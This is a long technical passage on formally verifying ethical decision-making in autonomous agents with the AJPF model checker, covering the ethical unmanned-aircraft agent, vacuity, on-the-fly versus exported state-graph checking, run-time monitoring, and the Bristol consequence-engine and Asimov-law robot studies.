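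| Base, landing, left | holds | fails | fails | fails |
| Landing, left, base | holds | fails | fails | fails |
| Landing, base, left | holds | fails | fails | fails |

The formulas rule out four of the five wrong orders, and φ4 alone would have ruled out all four. The φ1 formula cannot fail with these plans, because its list contains every concern and every plan violates at least one. It could fail only if an agent broke the turn-right rule while a plan that violated none of the concerns was still untried.

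Together, the four formulas establish that no untried plan has a less serious worst violation than the chosen plan. This rules out the most alarming mistakes, such as risking a collision with another aircraft to avoid breaking a minor rule. But when two plans have equally serious worst violations, the formulas do not distinguish between them, even if they differ in other ways.

The same gap would appear in the low-fuel scenario, where landing on the road and landing among the power lines both have damage to critical infrastructure as their worst violation. An aircraft that chose the power lines when the road was available would satisfy every formula of this form. In the brake-failure scenario, the worst violations of the three routes have different ranks (2, 3 and 4), so formulas of this form would be enough to establish the full order. The 2013 paper reports verification results only for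 the intruder scenario, which is one of the two where these formulas are not enough.

Dennis and colleagues write that "further similar properties", beyond the four formulas, can establish that the agent always chooses the most ethical option, but they do not list any. Later in the same section they still conclude that the agent is certain to make the most ethical choices, and *Formal Raising* summarises the group's work the same way. The four formulas do not support that conclusion. It may rest on other properties verified for the 2016 journal paper, since Dennis and Fisher wrote in 2018 that the group had verified several, including that the agent correctly obeys its policy.

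### A property for the whole order

For the three published plans, one more formula closes the gap:

□((B(concern(φ3)) ∧ B(concern(φ4))) → B(others_violate([φ3])))

If the agent selects a plan that risks hitting both an aircraft and objects on the ground, every untried plan must risk hitting objects on the ground. The correct agent passes this test, but the agent that lands too early fails because returning to base is untried and does not risk hitting objects on the ground. Together with the original four, this formula excludes all five wrong orders.

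The condition has to mention both concerns. Suppose the planner offered a plan whose only risk was hitting something on the ground. The agent should choose that plan over returning to base, since φ3 is less serious than φ4. A formula that applied only when the agent violated φ3 would not catch the agent wrongly returning to base, because returning to base does not violate φ3.

Dennis and colleagues are right that similar properties would suffice, because more formulas of this kind can express the plan order for any fixed policy. Adding a violation to a plan never makes it less unethical, so "at least as bad as the chosen plan" can always be written as a set of lists of concerns, where each untried plan must violate at least one concern from every list. But the number of cases doubles with each added concern. Four concerns allow 16 annotations and ten allow 1,024, and each annotation may need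 its own lists.

It is simpler to put the comparison into a rule and write a single formula:

□¬B(better_untried)

Here the agent can derive better_untried when it has selected a plan P, some plan Q is untried, and Q is less unethical than P under the plan order. This requires adding one belief to those in the 2013 paper, selected(P), which identifies the plan the agent has just chosen. For the intruder scenario, the comparison can consist of three facts: turning left is less unethical than both returning to base and landing, and returning to base is less unethical than landing. A larger policy would need a general rule that counts violations at each rank, starting with the most serious.

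Both faulty agents fail this property. One selects returning to base without having tried turning left, and the other selects landing without having tried returning to base. The correct agent passes because it never selects a plan while a better one is untried. If two plans tie, the agent may choose either.

The comparison should not simply reuse the agent's code for ranking plans. If that code reversed the ranks, the check would reverse them too and find nothing better among the untried plans. The four published formulas avoid this problem because their lists are fixed in the formulas themselves, so a mistake in the agent's ranking can show up as a failure.

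A formula can also name particular plans. In 2024, Dennis and Fisher distinguished properties that test whether a program implements its ethical theory correctly from properties that test whether the rules themselves are right. The second kind uses scenarios where people have already decided what the agent should do. One example is their requirement that the aircraft land on the road only if the empty field is unavailable. With the beliefs above, it could be written as □(B(selected(road)) → ¬B(untried_plan(empty_field))). A pilot could judge whether this is the right rule without knowing how the policy ranks anything. However, each formula covers only one pair of plans, and ten plans make 45 pairs.

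### Formulas that hold because nothing was left

A formula can also hold without testing much. In AJPF, p → q is shorthand for ¬p ∨ q, so it is true whenever p is false, which logicians call vacuous truth. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (Gurfinkel and Chechik, 2010) gives the example "every request is eventually followed by an acknowledgment". A system that never produces a request satisfies this, even if it could not acknowledge one.

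Vacuous passes are common in practice. Gurfinkel and Chechik cite researchers at IBM's laboratory in Haifa, who found that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. The IBM researchers also reported that these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment. *Bounded Loops* (2026) reports that commercial model checkers now routinely check for vacuity after a formula passes.

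In the intruder scenario, the check never tests the formulas for φ2 and φ3 on a choice between plans. The emergency landing is the only plan that violates either concern, and a correct agent attempts it last. If an earlier plan succeeds, the agent never lands, so the conditions of the two formulas are never true. If every earlier plan fails, the agent lands with no untried plan left, and others_violate(L) is then true for any list L. The check does test the φ4 formula on such a choice, when the agent returns to base while the landing is still untried.

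A standard vacuity check could miss this. Gurfinkel and Chechik describe a method that replaces part of a formula and checks whether the result changes. If the part occurs only once, replacing it with "true" or "false", depending on its position, is enough. Replacing B(others_violate([φ3, φ4])) with "false" in the φ3 formula produces a formula that means the agent never selects a plan that violates φ3. This is untrue because the agent lands in some runs, so the method would not report the original formula as vacuous. The method treats the belief as a single unit and does not check the list inside it or the rule behind it.

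No plan can violate a concern from an empty list, so others_violate([]) is true only when there are no untried plans. The formula □(B(concern(φ3)) → B(others_violate([]))) holds for the correct agent, so that agent never violates φ3 while it has an alternative.

The agent lands exactly when nothing better is left, which the requirement allows, so this pass does not indicate a mistake as the passes at IBM did. But the φ2 and φ3 formulas prove nothing here beyond what the φ4 formula proves, so four successful checks are weaker evidence than they appear.

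Missing records are a more serious danger. The rule for others_violate searches for an untried plan that would count against the agent, and succeeds if it finds none. If a programming error deleted the record of applicable plans too early, the search would never find anything, so all four formulas and the property □¬B(better_untried) would hold however badly the agent chose. Such an error is plausible, since Gwendolen empties its set of applicable plans as soon as it has chosen one.

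One safeguard is to check a formula that ought to fail, such as □¬B(untried_plan(return_to_base)). If the records are working, the model checker returns a run in which the agent turns left while returning to base is still untried. If it finds no such run, something is wrong with the records and the other results mean little. Running the formulas on a deliberately faulty agent serves the same purpose. Webster and colleagues did something similar when they planted a bug in their aircraft controller.

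### Beliefs added only for verification

Dennis and colleagues consider it undesirable that their own method puts beliefs and rules in the program solely for verification, because these could affect how the program runs.

The manual's account of Gwendolen shows how this could happen. When a step in a plan adds a belief, the interpreter creates a new intention to respond to that belief and resumes any suspended intention that was waiting for it. An extra belief can therefore start or resume a plan. Ethan's interpreter may insert its records without going through this step, but a record would still influence the agent's decisions if a programmer wrote a plan whose condition referred to it.

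The objection matters because AJPF's main attraction is that it checks the agent program itself. If engineers remove the extra beliefs before flight, the aircraft no longer runs exactly the program they verified, but if they don't, it carries beliefs it has no use for. Leaving them in seems better, at least for programs this small, because a reviewer can search the plans for any that refer to the extra beliefs. Removing them would require an argument that the program behaves the same without them.

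A cleaner solution would be a property language with operators for available plans and the concerns they violate. The model checker could then read this information from the interpreter, without the agent needing any beliefs about it. Dennis and colleagues considered this extension outside the scope of their 2013 work. The language in the 2024 manual has gained an operator for the intention to take a particular action, but still has none for available plans or ethical concerns.

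## Is the property fixed before the search, or checked as the search goes on?

When Dennis and colleagues verified the intruder scenario in 2013, they wrote their formulas before the search began, and AJPF tested each formula against the agent's states as it generated those states. The term "on the fly" refers to this testing. The formulas stayed fixed throughout the search, although the planner supplied the plans they compare only during a run.

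Four arrangements are easy to confuse:

- Building first: a tool generates every reachable state and stores the result as a graph, and a model checker then tests formulas on the graph.
- On-the-fly search: someone writes the formula first, and the model checker tests states against it while generating them.
- Plans arriving during the search: the formula refers to alternatives that the agent does not yet have when the search starts.
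- Checking in operation: a monitor tests the agent's behaviour while the agent works, or engineers verify the program again after its values change.

These can overlap. The 2013 check was an on-the-fly search in which plans arrived along the way.

### How an on-the-fly search works

To prove that a formula holds in every run, a model checker looks for a run in which it fails. AJPF uses a version of a standard procedure:

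1. Negate the formula. □(p → q) means that q is true whenever p is. Its negation is ◇(p ∧ ¬q), which means that at some moment p is true and q is false.
2. Turn the negation into a Büchi automaton, a small abstract machine that reads a run one state at a time. Some of its own states count as accepting, and it accepts an infinite run if it passes through an accepting state infinitely often. A run that ends counts as repeating its last state forever.
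3. Explore the agent and the automaton together, as pairs of an agent state and an automaton state. Whenever the agent moves to a new state, the automaton moves too, depending on which propositions are true there.
4. If the search finds a loop of pairs that includes an accepting state, stop. The agent has a run that satisfies the negation, and the path into the loop is the counterexample.
5. If a branch ends, or leads to a pair already visited, go back to the last point with an untried continuation. When no such points remain, the original formula holds in every run.

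The automaton for ◇(p ∧ ¬q) needs only two states, "clear" and "violated". It starts in "clear" and stays there until the agent reaches a state where p is true and q is false. It then moves to "violated", the accepting state, and never leaves.

In the intruder scenario, for example, suppose the planner has returned three plans: turning left, returning to base and making an emergency landing. A faulty agent tries the left turn first and the landing second, although returning to base is less unethical than landing. The formula to check is □(B(selected(landing)) → ¬B(untried_plan(base))), which means the agent selects the landing only after it has tried returning to base.

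| Step | Agent state | Automaton state | What the search does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: the three plans have arrived | clear | Goes on to B |
| 2 | B: the agent is turning left | clear | Finds two continuations and follows the one where the intruder disappears |
| 3 | C: the intruder is gone and the goal achieved | clear | Goes back to B and follows the other continuation |
| 4 | D: the intruder is still there, and the agent has selected the landing with the base untried | violated | Stops and returns the run A, B, D |

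The search never generates the states that follow the landing. If the agent is correct, it instead returns to base at step 4, and the automaton stays in "clear". The search then has to follow both outcomes of returning to base, and after that the landing, by which time the agent has already tried the base. When there are no continuations left to explore, the search has proved the formula.

State D is enough to show a violation because no later event can change the fact that the agent selected the landing without having tried the base. The automaton cannot leave "violated", so every continuation from D contains the loop that step 4 requires. A single state is also enough to violate any formula □(p → q) in which p and q are facts about one state. The ethical requirement takes this form because the agent records its options as beliefs.

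Unlike the ethical formulas, a formula such as ◇landed can hold even when the search reaches an accepting state. The automaton for its negation, □¬landed, has only one state, which is accepting, and it can continue only while the aircraft has not landed. Every run of an airborne agent therefore starts in an accepting state. The formula fails only if the aircraft can stay in the air forever, which the search detects when a path leads back to an earlier pair of program and automaton states. *Model Checking AORTA* (2015) describes a violation in AJPF as a path to an accepting state, which is enough for the ethical formulas but not for formulas in general.

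A checker can disprove an "always" formula by finding one bad state, but it must cover every reachable state to prove one. Checking the formula while generating states therefore saves work mainly when the agent is faulty. *Model Checking of vGOAL* (2024) criticises AJPF for exploring the whole state space for each property, but any checker that visits states one by one must do this when an "always" formula holds. AJPF's greater weakness is that it generates all the states again for each new formula.

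### Inside AJPF

AJPF extends Java PathFinder (JPF), a model checker for Java programs. The agent program runs in an interpreter written in Java, which runs on JPF's own virtual machine, a program that executes Java instructions. This virtual machine can save a state and return to it later. According to *Verifying autonomous systems*, AJPF uses this ability to branch where the environment's Java code makes a random choice, such as whether a sensor reports a survivor. AJPF follows one outcome, then goes back and follows the other.

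JPF's virtual machine is itself a Java program, so it runs inside a second, ordinary virtual machine. *Two-Stage Agent Program Verification*, by Dennis, Fisher and Webster, explains that AJPF runs the agent on the inner machine and runs the automaton and the search algorithm on the outer one, which is much faster. JPF gives each agent state a number, and the outer machine keeps a graph of these numbers and the transitions between them.

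The outer machine cannot easily look up a belief inside the agent. So before the search starts, AJPF lists the propositions in the formula, such as B(untried_plan(base)), and creates an object on the inner machine for each one. Each object checks whether the agent holds the belief and stores true or false, and the outer machine reads only that value.

To save time, AJPF generally checks the formula only at the end of the agent's reasoning cycle, as Dennis and colleagues explained in 2011. It does not detect a belief that appears and disappears within one cycle, so Ethan must keep its record of the selected plan until the cycle ends.

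Two further techniques reduce the number of states. AJPF treats some stretches of code, such as the start-up of the agents, as single steps. JPF also compares each new state with those it has already visited and abandons the path if it finds a match. Programmers have to set JPF to ignore data that is not part of the agent's state, such as a counter that goes up at every step, because otherwise every state would look new.

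### What a search costs

Running one virtual machine on top of another is slow. In 2011, Dennis and colleagues verified a program for two robots that find and burn rubbish on a 5-by-5 grid. Earlier studies had checked the same property with SPIN and with a version of JPF for one agent language.

| Checker | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 333,413 | 65 seconds |
| JPF, earlier version | 236,946 | 18 hours |
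| AJPF | 23,655 | 9 hours |

SPIN got through about 5,000 states a second, while AJPF needed more than a second for each state. AJPF did better in later measurements. It covered 343 states in 13 seconds when Dennis and colleagues checked a program for an unmanned aircraft and an air traffic controller. They still wrote that a verification typically takes minutes or hours, and days in extreme cases. These timings come from computers of the early 2010s, but *Model Checking of vGOAL* still called AJPF particularly slow in 2024.

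The number of states depends on the program, the formula and the inputs. In the 2011 experiments, it grew exponentially with the number of agents, and the formula made a smaller difference. In a scenario where one agent offers work to others, checking each of six formulas on the same three-agent system took between 79 and 294 states.

Even an agent with few plans can take a lot of computation to check because of its inputs. If a sensor can report any combination of n yes-or-no facts, there are 2ⁿ possible inputs at each moment and 2ⁿᵏ possible sequences over k moments. Three facts over four moments give 4,096 sequences. The search rarely has to follow them all separately, because sequences that leave the agent in the same state merge. If the agent keeps only the latest report, the three facts lead to at most eight different sets of beliefs, however long the run. But a record of the past keeps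 otherwise identical states separate. Ethan's list of tried plans, which helps make the ethical requirement checkable, enlarges the search in this way.

Engineers can shrink the search by leaving out inputs they consider impossible, such as a report that the brakes are both working and broken. The proof then depends on those inputs never occurring. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* recommends checking the agent against all combinations first and adding assumptions about the world afterwards, as separate logical statements that users of the proof can see.

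### Building the states first

Generating the states takes AJPF much longer than testing them. *Two-Stage Agent Program Verification* therefore describes a way to skip AJPF's test and export the state graph to another model checker. The exported file lists each state's number, the states that can follow it, and whether each chosen proposition is true in it. It contains nothing else about the agent's beliefs or plans.

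Dennis and colleagues tried this with SPIN, checking six formulas of increasing length against a program that directs four satellites into formation. Messages from the satellites could arrive at random each time the program took an action. The proposition counts below come from the published formulas.

| Propositions in the formula | AJPF alone | Building the graph | SPIN's check |
|---|---|---|---|
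| 1 | 11 min 20 s | 11 min 17 s | 4 s |
| 3 | 13 min 9 s | 13 min 4 s | 5 s |
| 5 | 15 min 27 s | 15 min 30 s | 7 s |
| 7 | 18 min 19 s | 18 min 18 s | 11 s |
| 9 | 22 min 14 s | 21 min 54 s | 16 s |
| 10 | failed | 22 min 3 s | 24 s |

For a single formula, exporting the graph saves almost no time, and both methods used about 410 megabytes of memory. Exporting helps when the same graph is used repeatedly. The longest formula contains all the propositions in the others, so its graph would work for all six. By these figures, building it once and running SPIN six times would take about 23 minutes. AJPF alone took 80 minutes for five formulas and ran out of stack memory while building the automaton for the sixth.

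Exporting to the model checker PRISM makes it possible to calculate probabilities, which AJPF can't do. When Java code makes a random choice, JPF follows every outcome but does not record how likely each one is. Dennis and colleagues added a component to the environment that lists each outcome with its probability. In normal operation, the component picks one outcome at random. Under AJPF, each outcome becomes a branch in the graph, labelled with its probability.

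They tested this on an aircraft whose radar detects an impending collision 90% of the time. PRISM calculated a probability of 0.9 that the aircraft takes evasive action whenever a collision threatens. This answer was obvious in advance, so the test showed only that the export worked. AJPF alone could check only that the agent evades once it believes a collision is coming. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) used the same export for a robot that tries to keep people from falling into a hole.

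Building the state graph before choosing the formula has two drawbacks. A certification authority would have to accept SPIN as well as AJPF, although SPIN has had far more use and testing than AJPF's own search algorithm. The search also has to generate every state, because the formula is not yet fixed. When the formula is fixed in advance, AJPF can sometimes skip states. For example, it can abandon a branch once the awaited event in an "eventually" formula has occurred. The exported graph of the largest aircraft program had 408 states, while AJPF's own check of a related formula needed 343.

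### When plans arrive during the search

The formula □¬B(better_untried) means that the agent never selects a plan while a less unethical one is untried. It doesn't name any plan, so it stays the same even though nobody had listed the plans when the search began. When the planner sends new plans, the agent stores them, a general ranking rule compares them, and AJPF checks whether better_untried is true.

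The proof still covers only the plans that the planner can return in the model. The 2013 planner was hard-coded to return the same three plans with the same annotations, so the search considered only that one set. It did not test how the agent would choose if the planner returned a fourth plan or different annotations.

The remedy is to treat the planner like a sensor and let it return every possible reply. Four concerns allow 16 annotations, so three plans can have 816 combinations of annotations if order does not matter. The published check took 21 to 25 seconds per formula. At that rate, checking one formula against every combination would take five to six hours. A fourth plan would raise the number of combinations to 3,876 and the time to about a day. These rough estimates are probably too high, since the runs share the states that come before the planner's reply.

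Such a check would be worth a day of computing because it would cover any planner that returns that number of plans annotated with those four concerns, including one that nobody has built yet. It would not show that the annotations are correct.

### Checking while the agent works

Costantini (2020) argues in *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents* that checks made before deployment are not enough for agents that learn, or for systems that other agents can join and leave. Designers cannot predict everything such an agent will perceive, and it may form goals and plans they never considered.

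Costantini proposes that the agent also check itself as it runs. The designer writes rules with up to four parts: the past events that trigger a check, the property that should then hold, later events that leave the check in force or cancel it, and a countermeasure if the property fails. The agent applies the rules when needed or at a chosen frequency. *Run-Time Ethics Checking for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles* (Brutzman, Davis and colleagues, 2013) had already proposed checking the ethics of unmanned vehicles during operation.

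For the aircraft, a monitor could test better_untried each time the agent selects a plan, and switch to the better plan before the aircraft moves. It would need the same records of available plans as the model checker. If it checked only every few seconds, it might detect a bad landing choice too late to change course.

A run-time monitor checks only the run that occurs, whereas model checking covers every run of the model. If an agent chooses badly only when two landing sites become unavailable in a particular order, a monitor could run on a thousand flights without encountering that order. A model checker would find the fault before the first flight, as long as the model includes those inputs. A monitor works better when the model is incomplete, because it uses data from the real sensors.

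Costantini writes that neither kind of check examines all of a system's possible behaviours, only those that the designer has specified. Both do test only the properties someone has written down, but a model checker tests each property against every run that the model allows.

Monitoring also takes much less computation, because it doesn't need a graph of possible states. Costantini cites experiments with one type of monitor in which the checking time usually grew in proportion to the number of events.

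Another option is to repeat the model checking whenever the agent's values change. In *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues consider systems whose users can adjust the ethical settings during use. They use model checking to test whether the settings for every context respect the key values of the people concerned. Repeating the check covers all runs of the changed program, but until the search finishes, the system has to keep its old settings or run without a proof.

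### What a new ethical question costs

The table compares the arrangements, with monitoring and re-verification on separate rows because they guarantee different things.

| Arrangement | What a pass guarantees | What must be known beforehand | Time and memory | Does a new formula need a new search? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building first | The formula holds in every run of the model | The program, the possible inputs and the propositions to record | One slow build that stores the whole graph, then seconds per formula in the SPIN tests | Only a quick search of the stored graph, if the graph records the right propositions |
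| On-the-fly search | The same | The program, the possible inputs and the formula | Generates the states again for each formula, but can stop early | Yes |
| Plans arriving during the search | The same, for the plans that the modelled planner can return | Also the range of possible plans and annotations | Grows with the number of possible replies | As for whichever search it is part of |
| Monitoring | The current run has not violated the rule so far | The rule and the events to record | A small cost during operation and no graph | No, but the new rule covers only later runs or suitably detailed logs |
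| Re-verification | The formula holds in every run of the changed program | The changed values | A new search after every change | Yes |

Suppose a regulator asks, after the intruder scenario has passed, whether the aircraft ever attempts the emergency landing with the left turn still untried. With an on-the-fly search, AJPF has to run again, which takes under half a minute for a program this small but could take hours for a larger one. With a stored graph, the answer comes in seconds if the graph records both "landing selected" and "left turn untried". If it lacks either, AJPF has to build a new graph.

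It is therefore useful to record more propositions than the first formula needs. In the satellite tests, each additional proposition added a little over a minute to an 11-minute build. Checking the 45 pairwise formulas for ten plans on the fly would take 45 searches. But the formulas use at most 20 propositions, two per plan (that it is selected and that it is untried), so a single graph could be used to check them all.

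Changing the ethical policy takes more work. If the regulator ranks the 500-feet rule above avoiding objects on the ground, the agent may choose different plans, and the stored graph describes a program that is no longer in use. Engineers then have to generate the states again and update any monitor that uses the old ranking.

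## What did model checking find when it was applied to robots?

Two later studies applied AJPF to decision programs for physical robots in Bristol, whereas the aircraft in the earlier examples existed only as a program. In both studies, a robot has to stop a person from walking into danger, and it predicts the results of its possible actions by simulating them.

### A robot that simulates its next action

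In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) gave a small wheeled robot a "consequence engine", which simulates each action the robot could take next and scores the outcome for the robot and for any human nearby. A score of 0 means safe, 4 means a low-speed collision, and 10 means a fall into a hole. In their example, a robot and a human are both heading for a hole.

| Robot's action | Score for the human | Score for the robot |
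|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 10 | 0 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 10 | 0 |

The robot would be safe if it turned left or stood still, but the human would fall. The robot can prevent the fall only by going right and colliding with the human, so it goes right.

In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015), Dennis and colleagues turned this idea into a filtering rule. The engine has a list of actor types in order of priority, with humans before robots. It adds up the scores for humans under each action and keeps only the actions with the lowest total. It then filters the remaining actions in the same way by the robot's scores. If several actions are left, the robot takes the one that brings it closest to its goal.

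In symbols, let s(h, a) be the total score for actors of type h if the robot takes action a. From a set of actions A, the filter for h keeps

{a in A : s(h, a) ≤ s(h, b) for every b in A}.

In the table, the filter for humans leaves only "ahead right", so the robot's own scores make no difference. Suppose instead that the human is standing still beside the hole, in no danger unless the robot bumps into them. The human's scores are then 4 for "ahead right" and 0 for the other actions, so the first filter removes "ahead right". The robot's scores are 10 for "straight ahead", 4 for "ahead right" and 0 for the other two, so the second filter removes "straight ahead". The robot can still turn left or stand still, and it picks whichever leaves it nearer its goal.

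Adding up scores within a group allows several smaller harms to outweigh a larger one, which Ethan's plan order avoids. With the scores above, three collisions total 12 and one fall scores 10, so the engine would let one person fall to prevent three collisions. The 2015 scenario had only two humans, and two collisions total 8, so this problem could not arise.

### The trials with physical robots

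Winfield and colleagues used a second robot to play the human. It drove straight ahead, could not detect the hole, and swerved to avoid obstacles, so the first robot could save it by getting in its way. The hole was a 60-centimetre square marked in software. Every half second, the engine simulated about 30 possible moves, looking ten seconds ahead for each.

With one "human", the robot succeeded in every run. The team then added a second "human" at the same starting distance from the hole. Over 33 runs, the robot saved at least one in about 58% and both in 9%. Winfield (2014), in a blog post also titled *Towards an Ethical Robot*, gives the counts: one saved in 16 runs, both in 3 and neither in 14.

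In those 14 runs, the robot had time to save one of them, but it "dithered". It started towards one, detected the danger to the other, turned, and reached neither. *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't* (Winfield, 2025) explains that the engine ran continuously, so the robot could change its decision every half second. The successful runs were partly due to luck, because the robots never started at exactly the same place and time. The engine therefore sometimes detected one danger first, and the robot committed itself before detecting the other.

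### A hole in a grid

AJPF needs a Java program with a finite number of states. The engine on the physical robot was written in Python and chose actions by a weighted sum of several measures, such as closeness to the goal and danger to the humans. The robot could also stand anywhere in the arena. Dennis and colleagues therefore wrote a new engine in Java, using the filtering rule, and replaced the arena with a 5 by 5 grid. They built the whole prototype in less than a week.

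The hole is the central square, and the robot and two humans start in a column along one side. At each step, the robot can move in a straight line to any square, while each human has a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. The engine predicts that the robot will fall if its path crosses the hole, and that it will collide with a human if its path crosses that human's square. It also predicts that any human next to the hole will fall.

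AJPF proved that the robot always reaches its goal, but it could not prove that the humans never fall. Humans sometimes fall when the hole lies between them and the robot, because the robot cannot reach them in a straight line without falling in first.

The team then also recorded in each state whether a human is in danger and whether the robot has a safe path to that human. With this information, AJPF proved that if the robot ever believes that human 1 is in danger and that it has a safe path to them, human 1 does not fall. It proved the same for human 2.

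PRISM calculated the probabilities from the exported states. Human 1 never falls, but human 2 falls with probability 0.71875. This is exactly 23/32 because it comes from a short series of 50% chances built into the model.

The difference between the two humans comes from the robot's first move. The robot cannot tell that anyone is in danger until the humans have moved at least once, so it begins by going to the safe square nearest its goal, which is always the same far corner. Whenever both humans then head for the hole together, the hole is between the robot and human 2. Dennis and colleagues note that the result would have been different if the robot had chosen at random among the safe squares equally far from the hole.

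Human 2 therefore falls in about 72% of runs, even though the formula about human 2 holds in all of them. The formula requires a rescue only when the robot has a safe path, and the robot's first move removed that path. The requirement for the aircraft has the same weakness because it ignores whether the agent's earlier choices removed a better plan. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that the engine simulates only one action at a time, so it cannot detect that an action will leave only unethical options later.

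The results from the grid differ greatly from those of the physical trials:

| Outcome | Physical trials | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human stays out of the hole | about 58% | 100% |
| Both stay out | 9% | about 28% |

Dennis and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the crudeness of the grid, where the robot can cross the whole area in one step. The robot therefore loses almost no time when it changes target, so the grid is poorly suited to detecting dithering. The physical "humans" also moved steadily, and small variations in their starting time and direction determined the result. The grid results are exact for the model, but they don't predict how often the physical robot will succeed.

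### A misplaced bracket

The printed formula for human 1 is weaker than the result described in the paper's text. Leaving out the robot's name, it is:

□(B(danger(h1)) ∧ B(path_to(h1))) → □¬B(h1(hole))

The first □ covers only the condition, so the formula means that if the robot believes at every moment of the run that human 1 is in danger and within reach, human 1 never falls. But at the start of a run, the robot does not yet believe that anyone is in danger. The condition is therefore false in every run, and the formula is true however the robot behaves.

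The text describes a formula in which the first □ covers everything:

□((B(danger(h1)) ∧ B(path_to(h1))) → □¬B(h1(hole)))

This version fails if human 1 is ever in danger while the robot has a safe path to them, and human 1 falls anyway. The bracket is probably misprinted, since the text consistently gives the stronger meaning, but anyone reusing the formulas would need to correct it.

### The engine without the grid

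Dennis and colleagues also checked the engine on its own. They gave it four abstract actions and four possible outcomes: a human falls, a human collides with something, the robot falls, or the robot collides. Any combination of outcomes could follow from any action, so each action had 2⁴ = 16 possible sets of outcomes. AJPF covered all 16⁴ = 65,536 possibilities for the four actions together.

To make this possible, the team had to store the predicted outcomes and selected actions as beliefs, much as Ethan records its available plans. They then proved that the engine selects an action that lets a human fall only if every other action does too. They also proved that it selects an action in which the robot falls only if every other action leads to the robot falling, a human falling or a human being in a collision. The first of these formulas is printed with the same misplaced □.

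These results apply to any simulator that returns these four outcomes for four actions, regardless of the grid's layout or how people move. They do not show that the simulator's predictions are right.

The formulas still miss some wrong choices, as those for the intruder scenario did. For example, a faulty engine could select an action that leads to a human colliding with the robot and then falling, when another action leads only to the fall. The first action scores 14 and the second scores 10, so the engine should have chosen the second. But the human falls either way, so the first formula holds.

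The priority order is also crude. Every harm to a human outranks every harm to the robot, so the engine would let the robot be destroyed if the only alternative was to move too close to someone. Dennis and colleagues give this trade-off as an example of what their language cannot express.

### A governor that follows Asimov's laws

In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (2019), Bremner, Dennis and colleagues stopped combining measurements into a single score, because people find such scores hard to interpret and because arbitrary numbers can make the search very large or even infinite. They also wanted a closer link between the robot's program and the model that AJPF checks, because the 2015 work had shown that it is difficult to extract an accurate model from Python code when the ethical reasoning is tightly integrated with the rest of the program.

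Their governor sits between the part of the robot that proposes tasks, such as walking to an object, and the part that turns tasks into movements. It has four modules:

- The simulation module predicts the results of each task. It assumes that the human is walking in a straight line to the object closest to that line, and that the human doesn't know which objects are dangerous.
- The planner module supplies more tasks if every proposed task would leave the human too close to danger. It suggests the first point on the human's predicted path that the robot can reach in time, and two more points further along.
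- The ethical decision module compares the tasks and selects one.
- The ethical black box logs the predictions, beliefs and comparisons behind each decision, so that people can examine it afterwards.

The planner allows this governor, unlike Arkin's, to start a rescue.

Bremner and colleagues used the three laws from Isaac Asimov's robot stories as a test code of ethics. A robot may not injure a human or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law. It must protect itself unless this conflicts with the first two. The team chose these laws because they are simple and well known, and does not recommend them for real use.

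The decision module compares two tasks as follows:

1. The task that leaves the human further from danger is better.
2. If they tie, the task that brings the robot closer to the objective it was ordered to reach is better.
3. If they still tie, the task that leaves the robot further from danger is better.
4. If they still tie, the better task is the one with the shorter walk when the human is close to danger, or the one with the longer wait at the meeting point when the human is not.

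The team added the fourth rule. A walking robot may fall over, so a short walk is safer in an emergency. When there is more time, arriving early allows for errors in the prediction.

The first three comparisons use thresholds. In most of the experiments, for example, the threshold for the human's distance from danger was 1.5 metres, so tasks that leave the human 2 metres and 2.5 metres away tie. A task that leaves the human 2 metres away beats one that leaves them 1.2 metres away, which beats one that leaves them 0.8 metres away. Without the thresholds, a one-centimetre difference in the human's distance could override an order, even when the human was safe.

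Setting the thresholds is also an ethical choice. Bremner and colleagues note that a high threshold for the robot's own distance from danger could make it more likely to protect itself.

### Every answer to every comparison

The team wrote the decision module with BDIPython, their own library for building BDI agents in Python, a language most roboticists already use. The library stores the agent's beliefs in a Python dictionary, a table of names and values. Each rule has a guard that tests the beliefs and a body that runs if the guard is true. A guard can also pick the best of several options using a comparison function the programmer supplies.

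A translator automatically converts the agent's rules into Java data structures that AJPF can run. AJPF therefore checks a model of the module, not the Python code that controls the robot, but nobody has to write that model by hand.

When the module compares two tasks under one of the laws, the environment returns one of three answers: the first is better, the second is better, or they tie. AJPF explores all three answers, and the check does not calculate any distances. Two tasks give 3³ = 27 combinations of answers for the three laws. Three tasks make three pairs, which give 27³ = 19,683 combinations before counting the fourth rule.

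To write the requirements as formulas, let safer_human(x, y) mean that task x is better than task y in the first comparison. Let nearer_objective(x, y) and safer_robot(x, y) mean the same for the second and third. P(p) means that p is perceptible in the environment, and here it refers to the result of a comparison. In this notation, the three properties described in the paper are:

- □(B(current(task1)) → ¬P(safer_human(task2, task1)))
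- □((B(current(task1)) ∧ P(nearer_objective(task2, task1))) → P(safer_human(task1, task2)))
- □((B(current(task1)) ∧ P(safer_robot(task2, task1))) → (P(nearer_objective(task1, task2)) ∨ P(safer_human(task1, task2))))

The third, for example, means that if the robot chooses task 1 even though task 2 is safer for the robot, task 1 must be better for the order or for the human.

Two of the printed formulas differ from this description. The first reverses the two tasks, so it forbids the robot to choose the task that is safer for the human. A correct governor would fail this check, so AJPF presumably checked the intended version. The third swaps the human's danger and the robot's danger, so it would allow the robot to choose a task that was worse for the human, as long as the task was safer for the robot or better for the order.

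The three corrected formulas catch every wrong choice between two tasks under the three laws. If task 2 is better in the first comparison that separates the tasks, choosing task 1 violates the formula for that comparison. The four published formulas for the aircraft did not catch every wrong choice. The formulas for the governor do not cover the fourth rule.

### When no task is best

AJPF verified each formula in under a minute with two tasks, but the first attempt with three was still running after a week, when the team stopped it.

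With three tasks, the comparisons can also contradict each other. The environment can report that task 1 is better than task 2, task 2 is better than task 3, and task 3 is better than task 1, in which case no task beats both of the others. BDIPython then treats the guard as false, so the rule does not run and the module selects nothing.

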